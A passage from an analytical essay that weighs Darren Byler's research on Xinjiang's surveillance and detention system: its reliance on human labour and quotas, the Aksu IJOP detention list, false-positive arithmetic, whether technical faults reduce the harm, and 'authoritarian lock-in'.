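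Byler also found that surveillance was weakening mosques and family life, and that the police counted this as success. At the Xiheba mosque, attendance in the first four months of 2018 was down 96.52 per cent on 2017. The local police credited an identity check at the door, along with the demolition of Uyghur housing, the return of migrants to their villages, political indoctrination and the detention of "problematic" residents. Residents had heard that anyone who entered the mosque more than 200 times would be sent to a camp. A machine at the door could count the visits, but it deterred people because the police might act on the count.

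Byler's main example of the reliance on low-level labour is the week of phone searches in Qidaowan. He attributes the 2,057 searches to 40 officers, or about 50 phones each, while The Intercept attributes them to 40 police stations, so the workload of a single assistant is uncertain. Qidaowan had about 6,600 minority residents, around two thirds of them adults. Byler estimates that police may have scanned the phones of as many as half of the Muslim adults in an average week. His estimate assumes that they scanned few Han phones and seldom scanned the same phone twice.

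The files come largely from the Mobile Police System, the software on the devices that officers carried in the street, so they are biased towards officers' actions. They can't show how much automated surveillance there was elsewhere. But they do show that in 2018, after the IJOP was in use, the police still needed a great many people to stop residents and search their phones.

Byler also found that political ideology was central to the system. One precinct took its staff to see *Operation Red Sea*, a film about Chinese special forces, and reported that they came back more eager to contribute to Xinjiang's stability. Byler reads such passages as a sign that state workers had to some degree accepted the campaign. The passages are weak evidence of belief, because their writers were reporting to superiors who punished disloyalty, and Baimurat remembered mainly terror.

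### Quotas and detentions

Superiors drove the work with quotas, incentives and punishments. Staff had to submit a set amount of intelligence, and a city-wide police report described many of their entries as "fillers created just to meet the intel quota". These included reports of children urinating in a lift, people being cheated when buying mooncakes online, and a shortage of cleaning supplies in police stations. Someone then had to sort through the entries by hand, work similar to that of Irani's data janitors.

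The leaders kept the quota but told staff to fill it with material about terrorism and minorities and to record full names and identity numbers. Byler argues that this gave workers a reason to profile Muslims and even to invent intelligence about them. The evidence for the incentive is direct, but the complaint shows only that staff padded their reports with trivia, not that they invented accusations.

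In the neighbourhoods where he had the best police data, Byler found that between 5 and 10 per cent of ethnic minority adults were in detention. Qidaowan had 278 detainees, about one minority adult in 15. China Leadership Monitor reports that Zenz calculated a higher rate, 12.3 per cent, from leaked county figures for spring 2018. Ürümchi sent Uyghur migrants back to their home villages for local officials to assess, and anyone detained there would have counted towards a rural total, so the gap does not mean that the city was lenient.

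### Whether other places can copy the system

Byler infers from the files that the Xinjiang system is hard to reproduce because it needs intensive human labour, ideological commitment and detention without trial. He compares it with Kuala Lumpur, where a small auxiliary police force wore face-recognition cameras made by the Chinese company Yitu. By his account, the Malaysian system kept undocumented refugees out of parts of the city, whereas the one in Ürümchi monitored Muslims to change how they lived. The comparison supports his claim that the same equipment can have different effects, but it doesn't isolate the effect of labour, because the Malaysian authorities also had different aims.

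Byler thought the system would also be hard to reproduce in Hong Kong. In 2021 Hong Kong had no comparable police assistants or neighbourhood watch units, and no settler population holding nearly all positions of power. But he acknowledged that the National Security Law of 2020 might lead to more human surveillance there.

Tibet fits Byler's inference less well. Chen Quanguo introduced convenience police stations there in 2011, and by 2016 the region had over 700. He then took the model to Xinjiang and, according to Zenz and Leibold, did in one year what had taken him five in Tibet. The two campaigns advertised almost the same number of police jobs per capita. A large surveillance workforce is evidently not hard to reproduce where the Party already controls the local administration and can pay for it. But Tibet did not have mass internment on anything like Xinjiang's scale, so Byler's argument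 holds better for the system as a whole than for its workforce.

Parts of the system have spread. According to Byler, police were trying out phone scanners on a smaller scale among the Yi in Yunnan and the Hui in Ningxia. Free Tibet's *Decoding China's Digital Surveillance in Tibet* describes big-data policing platforms in both Tibet and Xinjiang, with different software but a shared strategy. Human Rights Watch found that the system's basic designs resembled what police were planning across China. But ChinaFile's *State of Surveillance* (2020), which examined some 76,000 procurement notices from the whole country, judged coordination between the many local systems "partial at best".

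The largest recent study of such purchases is *Monitoring the Frontier* (Kondi, 2026), from C4ADS, a research group in Washington. Kondi argues that "the same architecture of surveillance and control" underpins China's presence in Tibet, Xinjiang, Inner Mongolia and Hong Kong. The study draws on 346,298 procurement records, most of them from 2019 or later. According to *The Paper Trail of Repression* (Introvigne, 2026), C4ADS searched these records for 165 Chinese terms, such as "facial recognition", and flagged any record with at least two. The search found 368 contracts in Xinjiang, 55 of which listed police bureaus as the buyer. C4ADS cautions that the most sensitive contracts may never appear online and that comparisons between regions are only "indicative".

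The Hong Kong purchases include fingerprint and palm-print systems worth more than $10 million, which the police bought in 2021 and 2023 from a subsidiary of the French company Thales (Tatlow and Feng 2026, *How China surveils the "Five Poisons"*). The contracts are good evidence that the police acquired biometric equipment, but equipment tenders are unlikely to show whether Hong Kong has daily home visits, intelligence quotas or internment camps. The study therefore supports the view that the technology is easy to transfer, but leaves Byler's claim about the whole system largely untested.

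### Automation since 2024

Some newer equipment takes over work that people used to do. *Hardwired Repression* (Kondi, 2026) describes an October 2024 contract for a vocational school in Yanqi, Xinjiang, due for completion by March 2025. The contract includes 15 face-recognition terminals at the canteen and building entrances. When a student breaks a curfew or enters a forbidden area, the system is meant to send an alert with a photograph and the student's details. This would replace a roll call, but someone would still have to deal with the student. A purchase contract also cannot show whether such systems have reduced the number of police, because that would require staffing figures from before and after installation.

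State papers cited in Tibet Watch's *Eyes Above the Plateau* (2026) show that police in Tibet have been buying drones to watch places where Tibetans have protested or gathered to pray. Human Rights in China's *Digital Rights Report* (2026) describes profiles that estimate a person's "political risk" before they have taken any public action. Drones could replace some foot patrols, and such profiling could replace some of the judgements that neighbourhood officers made in 2017.

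The most detailed recent account of police work in Xinjiang comes from Zhang Yabo, a Han policeman who served in a village in Hotan until late 2023. He told his story to Zenz for *Xinjiang's Repression of Uyghurs Has Evolved, Not Ended*, which Foreign Policy published in April 2026. By then the authorities had abandoned the most visible police tactics of Chen's time. But early in 2023 local officials received new quotas, this time for detentions of up to 15 days. To meet them, they searched the previous ten years of residents' lives for offences such as missing a flag-raising ceremony or owning dumbbells. Zhang's account mainly covers one village, and he does not make clear how far the officials relied on police databases. Even if software found the old offences, it was their superiors who demanded the detentions.

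## Whether technical faults lessen the harm

Byler believes the software's faults did little to protect people in Xinjiang, although one might expect software that often failed to have harmed them less than accounts of an all-seeing system suggest.

### The sceptics' case

In Real Life's *Potemkin AI*, Jathan Sadowski, a technology researcher at Monash University in Australia, gave sceptics a name for unreliable systems that their makers present as automatic although people do much of the work out of sight. The name refers to a Russian minister who built fake villages to impress Catherine II. One of Sadowski's examples is China's camera network, for which he cites a New York Times report that teams of people were still sorting photos and data by hand in systems that the police hoped AI would one day run.

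American AI policy experts gave Byler a similar example from Shenzhen. A camera system at busy junctions was meant to identify jaywalkers and show their faces on giant screens. It could not keep up, so workers sometimes collected the data by hand.

ChinaFile found that more than 8,500 state and Party agencies had bought surveillance equipment in about 22,000 contracts. They built their systems separately, and a system could lose track of a person who crossed a county line. But ChinaFile collected few procurement notices from Xinjiang, where the police had a regional platform, so this finding applies mainly to the rest of China.

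Sceptics can go further and argue that a state that doesn't mind detaining innocent people doesn't need AI to select them. There is good evidence of such indifference. *Digital Turban-Head* (Byler, 2023) quotes a former Uyghur police officer who said, "we would arrest people regardless of the truth of information". Informants, some of them paid, would report an ordinary funeral as an extremist gathering, and the police would arrest everyone who attended. The officer mentioned sentences to "education through hard labor" camps, which China abolished in 2013, so he was probably describing police work from before the IJOP. An official who worked with the IJOP told Human Rights Watch that after local arrest quotas came in, "we began to arrest people randomly". Those arrested included drunkards and people who argued with their neighbours.

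In December 2020 Maya Wang of Human Rights Watch called predictive policing platforms "a pseudo-scientific fig leaf" for repression and said in the same statement that technology was "turbocharging" it. Both descriptions can be true if the IJOP was poor at predicting violence but good at finding people who did things the state disliked. Software can supply thousands of names to police who need them to fill a quota.

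### Byler's reply

In *Ghost World*, Byler accepts that there is "a good deal of evidence" for the sceptics' view. But he argues that the detention of hundreds of thousands of Uyghurs after automated detection of Islamic activity online points to "the real effects" of AI-assisted policing. He gives no source for this number. Elsewhere, he writes that the police used years of WeChat history as evidence in "as many as tens of thousands of cases", a much smaller figure, though for a narrower category. His argument does not depend on the exact total, as long as software started a large number of the cases.

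In 2021 Byler told Tiezzi, in *Darren Byler on Life in Xinjiang, ‘China’s High-Tech Penal Colony’*, that people take the technology to produce "a kind of truth" about future crime, and that "this truth cannot be questioned" because advanced technology works as a black box. In *Primo Levi, Camp Power, and Terror Capitalism*, he said that technology-led policing "creates scripts of action that diminish the need and possibility for ...". An officer who follows such a script will act on a wrong alert as readily as on a right one.

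Byler thinks the technology often works well. He told the LA Review of Books that face-recognition algorithms trained on Chinese police data had become "extremely precise". He also told Tiezzi that face matches in the Ürümchi police files had probability readings of 95 per cent or higher, and concluded that the police could track registered people in real time. These readings are the software's own ratings of its matches. Measuring how often the software was right would require checking a sample of matches against the people's real identities, and Byler mentions no such test.

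### The Aksu list

A leaked spreadsheet from Aksu, a prefecture in Xinjiang, is the best evidence that IJOP alerts led to detention. An anonymous source in the region gave it to Radio Free Asia in late 2018, and Radio Free Asia passed it to Human Rights Watch in August 2020. The spreadsheet, titled "List of IJOP Trainees", names more than 2,000 people whom officials sent to camps between mid-2016 and late 2018. Human Rights Watch is confident that all of them are Uyghurs. About half are women. The columns include the date of detention, the batch in which the IJOP flagged the person, and a reason, usually in a sentence or two.

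Human Rights Watch checked the list in several ways. Uyghurs abroad recognised the names of 18 immediate relatives. Researchers also called a foreign phone number on the list and reached the sister of a woman they call Ms T. Officials had detained Ms T for "links to sensitive countries", because she had received four calls from that number in March 2017. Her entry records the length of the calls to the second.

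The IJOP flagged most people because of their relatives or the people they communicated, travelled or stayed with. Other reasons were studying the Quran without permission, using the file-sharing app Zapya, repeatedly switching off a phone, and being young. Officials detained one man who had not paid rent on his land. They detained a woman because she had gone to Kashgar once and stayed overnight in Hotan once, both in 2013. Officials gave terrorism or extremism as the reason for about 10 per cent of the people, but did not accuse any of them of committing, supporting or plotting violence. About four in five of that group were on the list because of a relationship with someone who had shared banned material or was in detention.

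The list covers only people officials detained, so it can't show how many others the IJOP flagged and officers then cleared. The earliest detentions date from about when the police were first buying equipment for the IJOP, so the platform probably did not start every case. For later detentions, the list is strong evidence that software turned ordinary phone calls and journeys into grounds for detention.

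### False positives and the meaning of "untrustworthy"

Even a very accurate system for predicting attacks would mostly flag innocent people, because attackers are rare. Suppose that a region has 10 million adults, 1,000 of whom will one day carry out an attack. A system flags 99 per cent of the future attackers and 1 per cent of everyone else. It would flag 990 future attackers and 99,990 other people, so about 1 per cent of those flagged would be future attackers. For half of the flags to be correct, the system could wrongly flag only about 1 in 10,000 of the other adults.

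The example probably does not understate how common attackers were. Byler told Tiezzi that only several hundred people had taken part in the attacks of the mid-2010s, out of about 12 million Uyghurs.

If independent investigators quickly cleared the innocent people, most of them might face no more than an interview. If the police detained everyone the system flagged, they would lock up about 101 innocent people for each attacker. The real campaign went far beyond 1 per cent, with local estimates for 2017 and 2018 putting the share of minority adults detained at 10 to 20 per cent. If the police in the invented region detained 10 per cent of adults, they would hold a million people, of whom at most one in a thousand would be a future attacker.

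The calculation only makes sense because each person in the example either will or will not carry out an attack, whereas no such fact settles whether someone is "untrustworthy." No later event could prove the police wrong to distrust someone, and if a former detainee never turns to violence, officials can credit the camp. The Aksu list even includes being generally untrustworthy as a reason for detention, so the police's judgment is used as evidence for itself.

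Confessions cannot settle the matter either. In *Primo Levi, Camp Power, and Terror Capitalism*, Byler explains that interrogators pushed detainees to confess to a "middle guilt", serious enough to justify the camp but not a prison sentence. Officials treated insisting on one's innocence as a "bad attitude". Even if a researcher found that the software and the officers often agreed about who was untrustworthy, this would show only that the software reproduced the officers' suspicions.

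Other parts of the system deal with questions that have right answers, such as whether a phone contains Zapya or whether a face belongs to the person named on the screen. Mistakes here can send the wrong person to a camp, so technical accuracy still matters to the people concerned.

### Why faults need not reduce the harm

Byler has not fully argued why technical faults need not reduce the harm, but his work and the Aksu list suggest four reasons. He gives two himself, that people have no way to appeal and that uncertainty affects how they behave. The other two, which concern the workers and the system's aims, are inferences from the evidence.

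A wrong flag can lead to detention because the person has no effective way to appeal. Byler told Jakes and Batke, in *ChinaFile Presents*, that guilt was "sort of presumed" once the authorities deemed someone untrustworthy. At first, some people got out through government connections or perhaps money, but in most cases it was very hard to get off the list. Human Rights Watch found that police and other officials decided on these detentions by themselves, although China's constitution requires prosecutors or a court to approve every arrest. Detainees had no access to lawyers.

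People also change their behaviour when they cannot tell what the police can see. Byler told ChinaFile that rumours "extend the reach of the surveillance system" by leading people to overestimate what it can do. Some Uyghurs buried old phones in the desert or froze data cards inside dumplings. Sadowski similarly argues in Real Life that surveillance has more power over people who believe a tireless machine is watching them, so his essay, which sceptics cite, doesn't support the idea that fake AI is harmless. In Xinjiang, though, people were also afraid because their neighbours were disappearing. Cameras that never led to an arrest would probably have frightened them less over time.

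Workers can make up for what the machines miss. Police assistants like Baimurat work in the streets and neighbourhood staff search homes, so a person could still be monitored even if a camera broke or an alert was missed.

Finally, a system that made no mistakes would still get people punished for lawful religious practice if the authorities had designed it to find that. In the Ürümchi police files, Byler found people detained for joining a Quran study group on WeChat or contacting relatives in Muslim-majority countries. Many of these acts were not yet crimes when they took place. The Aksu list includes a man detained for having studied the Quran in the mid-1980s. The record may have been accurate, and better software would have found more people like him. A perfect predictor of violence would flag only the 1,000 future attackers in the invented region, but the authorities were looking for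 something else when they treated prayer and family ties as warning signs.

### People who benefited from the gaps

A good objection to Byler's view is that gaps in the system did help some people. Vera Zhou got past checkpoints by using the lane meant for Han people, though Byler told Jakes and Batke that this worked "sometimes but not always". By 2021 police in northern Xinjiang had stopped using some checkpoints because the equipment had broken down and officials lacked the money or the will to repair it.

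The account an official gave Human Rights Watch in mid-2019 is better evidence because it concerns ordinary villagers. When the IJOP lost track of someone, officials had to visit and investigate. In the early days, if they marked the person as suspicious, the police and the village committee would take the person into custody. Later, officials rarely marked anyone as suspicious. They would ask a leading question, such as whether the villager had been working in the fields, and then record that everything was fine. There were too many alerts to check properly, and the official could not say whether conscience or exhaustion explained the change. A system that produced fewer and better alerts might have led to more detentions in that village. The account also qualifies the point that workers make up for the machines' faults, since overworked staff can also create gaps.

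The faults spared some people, but this protection was unreliable and unequal. Zhou could pass as Han and spoke standard Mandarin, advantages that Byler notes millions of Uyghurs and Kazakhs did not have. According to ChinaFile, the rights advocate Xu Zhiyong stayed in hiding elsewhere in China for nearly two months without using a mobile phone, but in Xinjiang, going without a smartphone was itself suspicious. Careless police work could also put people in camps, as the random arrests under the quotas show.

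### The limits of reeducation

The camps were also supposed to change how people thought, but Byler argued in 2020 that they could not fully do so, because people "know their own history". His evidence is mainly Zhou's story. After her release, she wondered whether she had loved her country enough, and she made sure to share her supervising officer's posts on WeChat. She later told Byler that all she had learned was that there was no real justice for people whom others saw as different and dangerous.

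Zhou is one student who left China and chose to speak to a researcher, so she cannot represent everyone who went through the camps. Byler himself had written in *Ghost World* that Uyghurs were adapting their behaviour "and slowly even their thoughts" to the system. Zhou's case is better evidence that outward obedience can hide disagreement. It also shows that a failed attempt to change someone's mind can do lasting damage, since she felt afterwards that she could no longer trust other people.

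### Authoritarian lock-in

In 2023 Byler, in *Handout on AI Concerns for Personal Freedoms and Government Misuse*, warned of "authoritarian lock-in", which he defined as the use of predictive technologies by authoritarian regimes "to eliminate morally legitimate activities that threaten their exercise of power". He contrasted it with the more common objection that predictive policing disguises racial profiling. Improving the software might reduce some kinds of bias, but the danger of lock-in grows as the software gets better at finding the people a regime wants to suppress.

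Byler adds that lock-in requires antidemocratic laws as well as technology. This makes it harder to accept another claim in the handout, that deliberate malicious use of surveillance "is not significantly different" from its misuse by democratic governments. He also says there that legal safeguards are the main difference between the two settings, though he fears that AI is outpacing them. Where courts are independent, a person whom the software wrongly flags can at least challenge the decision in court.

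The abandoned checkpoints show that parts of such a system can decay, but the detentions may last much longer than the equipment. *How China is breaking apart a people and its culture* (Financial Times, 2026) reports that human rights researchers believe many facilities in Xinjiang remain occupied. It cites official data, compiled by the Uyghur Human Rights Project, showing that more than 578,000 people were prosecuted in the region between 2017 and 2022. Byler's total for roughly 2017 to 2020 was 533,000. If the two figures measure the same thing, prosecutions slowed sharply after 2020, but people already serving long sentences would remain in prison whether or not the checkpoints still worked.
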